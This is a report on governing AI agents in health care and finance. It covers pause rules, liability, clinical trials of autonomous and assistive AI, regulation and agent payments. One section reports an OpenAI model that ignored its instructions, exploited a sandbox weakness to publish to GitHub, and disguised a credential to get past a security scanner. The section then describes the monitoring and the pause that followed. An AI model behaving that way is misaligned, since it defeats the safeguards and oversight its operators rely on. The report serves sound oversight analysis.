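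A rule for pausing the agent needs a numerical threshold for overrides. Suppose reviewers check 200 decisions a week and normally override 5%, or about ten. A rule that pauses the agent at 20 overrides in a week would cause a false alarm about once every seven years. If the true override rate doubled to 10%, the rule would have a slightly better than even chance of pausing the agent each week.

A clinic can pause an agent's authority without ending the service. If reviewers can recognise the fault, the agent can keep preparing cases, and requiring reviewers' approval before it acts protects patients. If they can't, or if the agent has found a way around its limits, the clinic should switch the agent off.

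### OpenAI's pause of a long-running agent

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew an agent from internal use, changed it and then restored some access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited, monitored use the model, which could work alone for very long periods, behaved in ways that the company's tests had not detected.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the public project it was working on had instructions to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to prevent such access, and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

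In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Its output described this as a way to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a system that approved actions one at a time might have missed the purpose of the sequence.

OpenAI paused access and made four main changes. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

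This is a good model for restoring an agent's authority, because the tests came from the actual failures and the agent did not immediately regain wide access. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no figures for the replay and admits that the model does not always repeat the same behaviour. It rates every missed action as low in severity, but one was a command to end every process the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. In a hospital, an independent reviewer should decide how serious such a near miss was.

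OpenAI restricted more of its work in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. A hospital could likewise restore an agent's authority one clinic or one class of drug at a time.

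### What a workable shutdown needs

OpenAI could pause its model without leaving a patient short of medicine. A clinic has to stop the agent and keep the service running.

To stop the agent, the clinic needs a switch outside the agent's control that revokes its credentials and cancels unsent orders. Someone on duty must have authority to use it without asking the vendor. The clinic also needs a list of unfinished cases, because a patient whose request disappears may assume the medicine is on its way.

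After a shutdown, the clinic needs people to do the agent's work. If the agent handles 1,000 prescription renewals a week and a doctor takes six minutes over each, staff must find 100 hours a week. A clinic that can find only 40 will fall behind by 600 patients a week. It could give priority to patients who are about to run out of medication and arrange emergency supplies with pharmacists, but it should not let the agent's workload grow far beyond what staff can take over. Those staff also need to have kept up their skills.

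The clinic could test the plan by switching the agent off for a morning each quarter, measuring how long patients wait and checking whether anyone still knows how to use the old system. If the state cancels Doctronic's agreement, the company loses its legal protection as soon as it receives notice, so its doctors also need to be ready to take over.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspends some enforcement by the state's licensing division but preserves every legal remedy an injured patient has. The company also agrees to protect the office and the division from claims arising from its work. But a right to sue does not settle who is liable. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible. Michelle Mello, a health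 law professor at Stanford, says it is unclear whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility, because the courts have not yet had to decide.

The patient would have difficulty proving negligence, which generally requires showing that a person or company failed to take reasonable care. The doctor may have followed the approved procedure, the company may say that its testing was reasonable, and the developer of the underlying model may never have known about the prescription. All of them could avoid liability even though the agent made an obvious mistake.

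The company's terms of service can make it even harder to bring a claim. In March, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported that Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says companies in its pilots may not "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm. Narrower disclaimers may still be allowed, so the state should publish the wording it accepts.

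### Malpractice insurance

The office also says that companies must have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or insure themselves, before they enrol a patient. Doctronic's original agreement lists adequate financial resources among the company's obligations, but not insurance. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, still advises health care providers to check their own exposure, because the rules on malpractice are unsettled.

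An insurance policy helps an injured patient only if it covers the error and the insurer can pay. Many malpractice policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so an injury that appears after a 12-month pilot has ended could go uncovered. A company that insures itself can pay only if it has the money, and a start-up may have failed by the time a court decides a case.

Liability may also be too small to make a company careful enough. If a serious error cost $200,000, as in the earlier example, and happened once in 10,000 renewals, the average cost would be $20 per renewal, five times the $4 that Doctronic charged at launch. A company that had to pay the full cost would have a strong reason to reduce errors or raise its price. But companies pay only for the harm that patients notice, prove and claim for, so insurance can't replace limits and testing.

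### The EU directive and the Air Canada case

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes some compensation claims easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they may presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

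The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would help a patient injured by a defective prescribing agent, but not a saver whose agent chose a bad investment. The patient would still have to show that the product was defective, or qualify for the presumption, and a single bad outcome may not be enough.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned wrong information rather than an action by an agent. Still, it would be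 strange to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer but not for a payment that its agent made.

### Blaming someone who had no control

Institutions may try to settle who answers for harm by putting a person's name on every decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers.

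The threat of blame makes people act more safely only if they can do something to prevent the harm. A doctor with ten minutes, the full record and the power to refuse a prescription renewal can check more carefully, but one whose name goes automatically on 1,000 renewals a week can only accept the risk or resign. Blaming the second doctor for an error also leaves its cause in place, so the agent may repeat it.

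Utah requires a licensed doctor's name on every AI prescription. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls this doctor accountable and says the usual licensing standards are unchanged. But under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several conduct rules against a doctor who relies on the agent, has no direct contact with the patient and is only the named prescriber. This exemption is fair to a doctor who never saw the case, although a patient could still sue. It also means the doctor's name provides little protection once prior approval ends.

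Responsibility for harm should follow control. The developer should answer for faults in the agent, the institution for the limits and staffing it chose, and the reviewer for careless work when they had enough time and information to do it properly. UK finance applies a similar idea by holding named senior managers accountable for the areas they run. A harmed patient should not have to work out who was at fault, so the institution could compensate the patient first and then recover the money from the developer under their contract.

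### Reporting incidents and near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but didn't, for example because a pharmacist noticed the wrong dose. Suppose doctors and pharmacists stop 19 of every 20 serious errors, and the errors they miss harm one patient a year. A clinic that records only harm learns of one error a year, while one that also records near misses learns of 20.

For pilot programs in which AI diagnoses and treats patients, Utah requires companies to report severe harm, data breaches and critical system failures within 24 hours. A report automatically pauses the AI's independent action and returns every case to a doctor. Doctronic's original agreement requires only monthly reports and sets no 24-hour deadline for disclosing harm, a delay that can matter, as the Medicare breach showed.

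A useful report includes the agent's version, the log, what information the agent had, what it did and who stopped the error. Other institutions that use the same version should hear about serious faults at once, without patients' names, because they may have the same problem. Pharmacists and patients need a way to report directly to the regulator, since the company can't disclose harm it doesn't know about.

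People report less if each report counts against them. Utah says its agreements treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working and give companies nothing to gain by escalating less. Institutions should treat reports of near misses similarly. They should expect the number of reports to rise when they first encourage them, and should not take the rise as evidence that the agent has become less safe. They should still penalise anyone who conceals an incident.

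### Growth without fresh scrutiny

Mello warns in Marketplace that health systems approve one use of AI and "pretty quickly" end up with a much larger AI presence than they had envisioned. Doctronic was already in talks in June to expand into Arizona and Wyoming. In nine months, Utah went from AI prescription renewals to a pilot in which AI starts treatment.

Utah did examine the newer pilots separately. Outside clinicians and a working group from the medical board review proposals, and the state says that systems that start treatment face closer scrutiny. Yet it describes a pass mark of 95% agreement for those systems, compared with more than 98% for Legion's renewals. The lower mark may be reasonable, since Nolla's drugs go on the skin and doctors may disagree more about acne than about a repeat prescription. The state should explain the difference, or a company with a riskier product could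 cite the lower mark as a precedent.

Growth in an agent's authority is harder to notice when nobody formally decides on it. A vendor adds five drugs, a manager raises the age limit, and reviewers start to check 5% of cases instead of 10%. Each change may be small enough to approve by email. Once a year, an institution could list all of the agent's current permissions and ask whether it would approve the whole job if a vendor proposed it today. If not, the agent should go back to the last set of permissions that the institution approved on evidence.

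## Health care: what trials show about wider clinical roles

Renewing a prescription is one of the simpler jobs in medicine, and companies already want their agents to do more. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, thinks AI could soon prescribe for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026). The best evidence on whether this would be safe comes from AI's performance in other clinical roles.

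Some trials measure whether an AI agrees with experts, others measure whether clinicians make fewer errors when they use it, and a few measure whether patients are healthier afterwards. When a clinician makes the final decision, the results may be good because the clinician ignores the AI's worst advice, so good results in these trials are weak evidence for letting the AI act alone.

### Eye screening without a doctor

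The main precedent for unsupervised AI in medicine is IDx-DR, which does a much narrower job than an agent. It checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. In 2018 it became the first AI in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

IDx-DR checks only whether adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy have more than mild disease. Those who do should see an eye specialist, and those who don't should normally be checked again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, the system gives no diagnosis.

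Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took a wider set of images, which a specialist centre graded. For the 819 patients with complete results, the two compared as follows:

| | Centre found more than mild disease | Centre did not |
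|---|---|---|
| AI detected it | 173 | 65 |
| AI did not detect it | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detected) was 87.2%. Its specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it cleared) was 90.7%. About 4% of the patients it cleared had the disease. However, it detected 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight.

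The sensitivity target was 85%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 patients had no grade from the centre, and if the AI was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%. An almost identical version had reached 97% in the laboratory, which is a good reason to test in ordinary clinics. Abràmoff also founded the company that makes the system.

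Even the worst case compares well with the alternatives. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, although those studies had different patients. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the eye examinations they should.

The task is also unusually suitable for an AI that works alone. A specialist examines everyone it refers, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit but not directly to treatment. Most of the cases it misses are less advanced, and next year's check may find them. The main danger is that patients think they have had a full eye examination. The system did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma, because it was not designed to look for that.

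Later studies mostly concern access and accuracy. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that the system, now called LumineticsCore, gives its result during the visit, so patients don't have to wait for a specialist to read the images. In a randomised trial called ACCESS, autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. A rival system, AEYE-DS, has since been tested in three prospective studies with over 1,200 patients. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for its maker, report these studies in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*. These results don't show how many people kept their sight, but early treatment is known to prevent vision loss, so it is reasonable to expect some benefit.

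The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics use the system. It accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. When the company developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera, it funded a new study at eight clinics, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Developers of clinical agents could likewise fund a new study after a major update. But *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician removes a continual source of feedback. A clinic that never checks negative results won't know if the system starts to miss more cases.

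### Checking clinicians' decisions in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes during each visit, but the clinicians make every decision. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one makes the clinician read a warning before continuing.

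*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. When GPT-4.1 did the rating instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, so studies that rely only on a model's ratings may exaggerate the benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

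Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the same tool more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, they estimated that the AI group had about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. But the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so it is unclear from the trial whether the tool improved patients' health.

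A benefit of this size would be hard to detect. If the tool cut the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, a simple trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of finding it, and a trial that randomises clinicians would need more. Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and says she would have missed its significance without the tool. A specialist confirmed a heart defect, and finding it could change the child's life without affecting the trial's main result.

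Reviewers of 2,000 records from the trial found that officers with the tool were more likely to write down an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) therefore credits the tool with better decisions. But the two groups did not clearly differ in how they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or managed high blood pressure, and the AI group identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. The tool may have improved the notes more than the care. If so, the fall in errors that the earlier study found in 2025 is probably too large, because its reviewers also worked from the notes.

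An expert panel examined 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An agent that acted on all 1,000 would have made those 42 mistakes. But the panel also judged clinicians' responses to the warnings unjustified in 72% of cases, and clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth. The tool was not accurate enough to act alone, but clinicians failed to use much of its good advice, which fits Green's claim that people are poor at deciding when to overrule an algorithm.

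Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. It cost about four cents per patient and did not noticeably lengthen visits. A clinic network could reasonably adopt it on that basis, though the health benefit remains unproven.

### Interviewing patients before a visit

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) has a wider role, because it questions patients and suggests diagnoses to them. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation, could stop it, and afterwards corrected any errors with the patient. Another clinician then saw the patient and made the decisions.

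The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. In the 98 cases analysed, they noted one hallucination (an invented statement) and clarified medical information in five, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. Specialists who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective.

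This is encouraging evidence about agreement, but it is little evidence of how AMIE would do alone. None of the 98 conversations was stopped, but the upper bound on the rate of stops is still about 3%. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the study left out pregnancy, mental health complaints and people who could use only a phone. The study had no control group, so it could not show whether patients did better with AMIE, and it did not test whether AMIE's plans were non-inferior to the clinicians'.

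The comparison with clinicians was not fully independent either. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google's special chatbot shows a strong future* reports that the clinicians read AMIE's transcript before 44 of the visits and said it could have changed their approach in 25. Some of AMIE's suggestions may therefore have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers judged it against. AMIE, however, had only the conversation to work from, while the clinicians could also examine patients and order tests.

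AMIE has also managed illness over several visits, but only in simulation. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, specialists judged its reasoning non-inferior to that of 21 primary care doctors across 100 invented cases. Google and Included Health, a US virtual care provider, have announced a nationwide randomised study in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study does not appear to have results yet. If it measures missed diagnoses and hospital admissions, it will be far more useful than another comparison of written plans.

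A large Chinese experiment tested how well people answer medical questions with a chatbot and no clinician. According to *دراسة حديثة*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, researchers randomly assigned 2,400 adults to use either LungDiag, a lung disease tool built on GPT-4o, or an ordinary web search. The LungDiag group answered 81.2% of questions about diagnosis correctly, compared with 54.5% for the web search group. The gap was much smaller on questions about how urgently a patient needed care, which the groups answered correctly 53.4% and 47.1% of the time.

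These results are better than those of Bean and colleagues, whose participants did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources. Using a specialised tool may partly explain the better results. But both studies used invented cases, and people with a chatbot still often chose the wrong level of care. For a patient at home with chest pain, choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the disease.

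### An agent that would adjust heart drugs

ADVOCATE, a US government programme, is paying for agents that would decide far more than any of these systems. It began in January with a call for proposals from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026). The agents are for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. Many of these patients have little access to specialist care because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

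A clinician would prescribe the agent to a patient, much like a drug. The agent would read the patient's records and data from wearable devices, answer questions, arrange appointments and call in the clinical team when necessary. It would also change some existing prescriptions by itself, including those for high blood pressure, heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. Doctronic's agent has a much narrower role and may not change a dose.

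A second AI, the supervisory agent, would check the first one's proposed actions and either let them proceed or send them to a clinician. It could also impose a hard stop and switch the first agent to a safe mode. ARPA-H wants this to replace the current practice, in which clinicians approve every output. The agency requires the two agents to stay technically independent, which should reduce shared errors. But both will use the same patients' records, so gaps in those records could still cause errors in both.

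The programme has three phases:

1. In the first year, evaluators test the agents on synthetic patients. Fewer than 5% of results may contain a serious error, and over 85% of the agent's actions must be appropriate.
2. In the second year, they compare the agents with cardiologists, using people with real or simulated records. The limit for serious errors falls to 3%, and the standard for appropriate actions rises to 95%.
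3. In the last 15 months, health systems randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, deaths and other serious harm.

The third phase is the most valuable because it would measure patients' health instead of agreement. The earlier pass marks are too lenient for unsupervised work. If 3% of an agent's decisions were serious errors, it would make 300 such errors in 10,000 decisions. A supervisory agent that caught 95% of them would still miss 15, whereas the renewal example broke even at one additional error in 10,000. Patients with no cardiologist may gain enough to justify a higher error rate, but only the randomised studies can establish that.

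A good result in those studies may not apply to the final version of the heart agents, because ARPA-H expects developers to update them remotely in response to feedback from the trial. IDx-DR's makers fixed every part of their system before its trial began, so the results applied to the version they sold.

ARPA-H announced the teams in September 2026 and has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build an agent for patients, and Stanford University will build the supervisor. Updoc plans to check every proposed action against rules written by clinicians, which would put some of the limits outside the model. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will run the agents in their health systems, and Kaiser's plan includes silent trials. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Developers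 must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months, so no agent has to be ready for review before autumn 2028.

### Routes to permission

IDx-DR reached clinics through the FDA's ordinary route for medical devices, in which the manufacturer says what the device is for, tests it on suitable patients and receives authorisation for that use. This route works well when a system has one task and a measurable right answer. It is harder to apply to an agent that can discuss any symptom, because no single trial can cover everything the agent might do. Frequent updates make this harder still, although a change control plan can deal with some of them.

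Doctronic's agent was allowed to handle prescriptions under a waiver, rather than through this route or a professional licence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A state cannot waive federal law, so the programme can continue only if the FDA still chooses not to intervene. The waiver let the trial start quickly, but it means patients are using an agent that has had less independent testing than a new device would.

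Eric Bressman and colleagues have proposed a licence for clinical AI that would resemble a doctor's. An AI would have to demonstrate competence, work under supervision and stay within a defined scope of practice, and a regulator would keep monitoring it. A licence could suit a broad role better than a device authorisation does. It would also give a regulator a familiar way to restrict or suspend an agent.

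However, an agent's skills may not carry over to related tasks and can change with an update, so an AI licence would need to be much more detailed than a doctor's, listing the specific tasks and versions it covers. Such a licence might closely resemble a device authorisation with better monitoring afterwards.

The State of Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate four long-term models, along with about 40 proposals for new pilots:

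| Model | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative practice | AI works with a doctor, who oversees it | The doctor may approve its errors |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a "digital residency", and the licensing division enforces the rules afterwards | An update may invalidate what the AI showed in its residency |
| Clinical trial framework | Permission depends on evidence from structured, monitored trials | Trials need many patients to detect rare harm |
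| AI lifecycle management | Regulators monitor harm, bias and changes in performance for as long as the AI is in use | Patients may suffer harm before anyone finds a fault |

The digital residency comes closest to Bressman's idea and to the staged release that Utah already uses. It would be more convincing with a pass mark and independent examiners. The state also cannot make the FDA evaluate the AI's training. The models can be combined. For a heart agent, a trial could establish the benefit, a residency could test the agent in local clinics, and monitoring could continue afterward.

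The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to taking doctors out of these decisions. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants AI to assist doctors rather than replace them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, has warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and doctors, and he is also concerned about a slippery slope. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians told Managed Healthcare Executive that human involvement is still needed to guarantee appropriate care.

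The AMA is right that the trials don't yet support removing doctors from broader roles, although doctors have a financial interest in remaining necessary and eye screening shows that AI can do at least one job safely without them. Lance Downing, a doctor at Stanford, sees little risk in AI renewals themselves. He worries more that they could become the default for people on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, while richer patients keep seeing a doctor. An agent could pass every safety test and still have this effect, so regulators should record who uses it and what other care those patients receive.

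### Legal limits on therapy and insurance denials

Some states have restricted which clinical tasks AI may perform. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year.

A therapy chatbot may talk for hours with someone who is suicidal without the user noticing, or the software detecting, that the conversation is doing harm, so caution is justified. But a complete ban also blocks supervised trials that could show whether AI helps people who can't get a therapist. In a 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, users' symptoms of depression improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Staff monitored the messages, so the trial supports further supervised research rather than unsupervised therapy.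 A ban on products marketed as therapists may also push people towards general chatbots, which nobody has tested for this purpose.

California takes a narrower approach to AI in health insurance. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has allowed insurers to use AI when they review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can use AI to approve requests, which is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The law protects patients only if the professional examines the case, so regulators should check how long reviewers spend on denials and how often appeals overturn them.

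### Which tasks are ready

Diabetic eye screening is the only task here with good evidence for unsupervised action, and only for the patients and equipment in the authorisation. The evidence for the other tasks is weaker:

| Task | Best evidence so far | Reasonable role now |
|---|---|---|
| Check a clinician's notes and plans | Fewer recorded errors, no proven gain in health | Assistance |
| Interview a patient before a visit | Agreement with the final diagnosis in 90% of 98 cases | Assistance, with a clinician's review |
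| Renew a routine prescription | Agreement with doctors in Utah's pilot | Assistance, with prior approval |
| Provide therapy | Improved symptoms in a trial that staff monitored | Supervised research, where the law allows it |
| Diagnose and treat a new complaint alone | Simulations and supervised interviews | None outside a supervised trial |
| Adjust heart drugs | No results from ADVOCATE yet | None outside a supervised trial |
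| Refuse insurance cover for treatment | None from these trials | None |

Prescription renewals are probably the closest to joining eye screening, at least for low-risk drugs and stable patients. The task is narrow, a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and many cases are routine. But Utah has mostly compared its agent with doctors who saw the same information, whereas the eye system's developers used an independent standard that was better than ordinary practice. A trial that gave independent doctors the full medical record and followed patients for several months would provide much better evidence than a higher rate of agreement with the doctors in Utah's comparison.

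## Finance: agents that advise, pay and trade

An agent in finance may work for a bank, one of its customers or a trading firm. These roles need different limits because their mistakes spread at different speeds and some are harder to undo than others.

| | A bank's internal agent | A customer's agent | A trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Assess a loan application, draft advice or answer a complaint | Pay a bill, buy insurance or switch a savings account | Decide what to buy or sell, and send the orders |
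| What can go wrong | It refuses good applicants, drafts unsuitable advice or leaks data | It pays a fraudster or picks the wrong product | It sends faulty orders, or sells at the same moment as everyone else |
| How fast? | Over weeks, as one fault affects case after case | Within seconds, for an instant payment | Within seconds or minutes |
| Can anyone reverse it? | Often: a bank can reconsider a loan, but can't recall leaked data | Sometimes: a card payment is easier to recover than a bank transfer | Rarely: the firm can trade back, but at a new price |

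Bank staff have the most time to notice an agent's mistake when the agent works internally. But an applicant who is wrongly refused a mortgage may lose the house before the bank reconsiders. A person who reviews a trading agent's orders afterwards can learn from a loss but can't prevent it.

### What UK firms let agents do

The best recent evidence on current use is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth AI survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. Most of the agents had little authority:

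| What the agents do | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make and carry out | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

One firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times.

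The survey covers only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The share using any kind of AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the two surveys differed in respondents and scope, so some of the rise may not be real growth. Percentages of firms also don't show how uneven the use is. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

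CIO Dive reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. This seems to contradict the 2%, but the two surveys probably define autonomy differently. An agent that acts within predefined rules has some autonomy on most definitions, and 46% of the UK firms had such an agent.

Nearly all the firms (94%) had company-wide AI policies, but DIGIT reports that only about half carried out ongoing monitoring after launch, and about half reviewed their systems periodically. Firms also understood bought systems much less well than their own. Lewis Silkin reports that the share relying on deep technical understanding was 77% for systems built in-house and 24% for those from outside suppliers. A bank in that position could give an agent more authority without knowing whether its supplier had changed the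 model.

### A payment by a customer's agent

Suppose a customer asks her agent to renew her home insurance for no more than £400 before her policy ends on 30 June. A well-designed payment would go through these steps:

1. The customer gives the agent a mandate, a record of what it may buy, the highest price, the deadline and whether it may commit her without asking again.
2. The agent proves its identity to the insurer. It uses its own credentials, not her banking password.
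3. The bank or card network sets a cap of £400 for a single payment. It enforces the cap outside the model.
4. The agent finds a policy for £380. The customer confirms the final terms, unless her mandate already allows the agent to go ahead.
5. The bank checks the payment against the cap and the mandate, pays, and keeps a record of both.
6. If she later disputes the payment, the bank compares what she asked for, what the insurer offered and what the agent bought.

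The cap limits only what she pays for the policy. If the £380 policy excludes floods and her old one covered them, a flood could cost her tens of thousands of pounds. Confirmation gives her a chance to notice the exclusion, but only if the agent shows it to her and she reads it. For products like this, the mandate should also list the terms she can't do without.

The agent may also have a conflict of interest. If its maker earns a commission from insurers, the agent could recommend a worse policy that is still within the mandate. Four UK regulators, including the FCA, told businesses in October to consider how they disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Disclosure gives little protection to people who chose an agent to avoid studying the options themselves.

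Few customers have delegated this much. Consumer research for the FCA found that 16% of people used AI to help with their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare. Only 13% would give AI real-time access to their banking data, and willingness fell as the AI's autonomy rose.

### How two payment schemes prove authority

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records what the customer agreed to. If she is present for the purchase, she signs a "cart mandate" that lists the exact items and price, using a cryptographic key held on her device. If she will be absent, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The bank and the card network receive a third record showing that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

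Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, focuses on identifying the agent. The agent signs its messages to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a key that belongs to an agent Visa has approved. Each signature applies to one website and expires quickly, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. This check helps a shop distinguish a customer's agent from a hostile program. Visa handles the customer's spending limits separately, through the card credentials it issues for agents.

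In the insurance example, Visa's signature would help show that the request came from a genuine agent, while Google's mandate would help show that the customer had allowed a payment of up to £400. A bank needs both, because a genuine agent can exceed its instructions and a stolen agent can present a valid mandate. The two schemes can work together, but neither can show that the agent chose well. A signed mandate for "good home cover under £400" proves what the customer asked for, but almost any home policy under that price could fit the request.

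### Who bears the loss

Neither scheme changes the law on refunds, which depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. The UK rules give clear answers in some cases and not in others:

| What went wrong | Likely result under UK rules |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's credentials and pays himself | The payment is unauthorised, so the bank normally refunds it unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
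| The agent pays £600 on a £400 mandate | Uncertain: the customer never agreed to £600, but the bank may say that she gave the agent access |
| The agent buys a poor policy for £380 | The payment is authorised, so she must complain to the insurer or the agent's provider |
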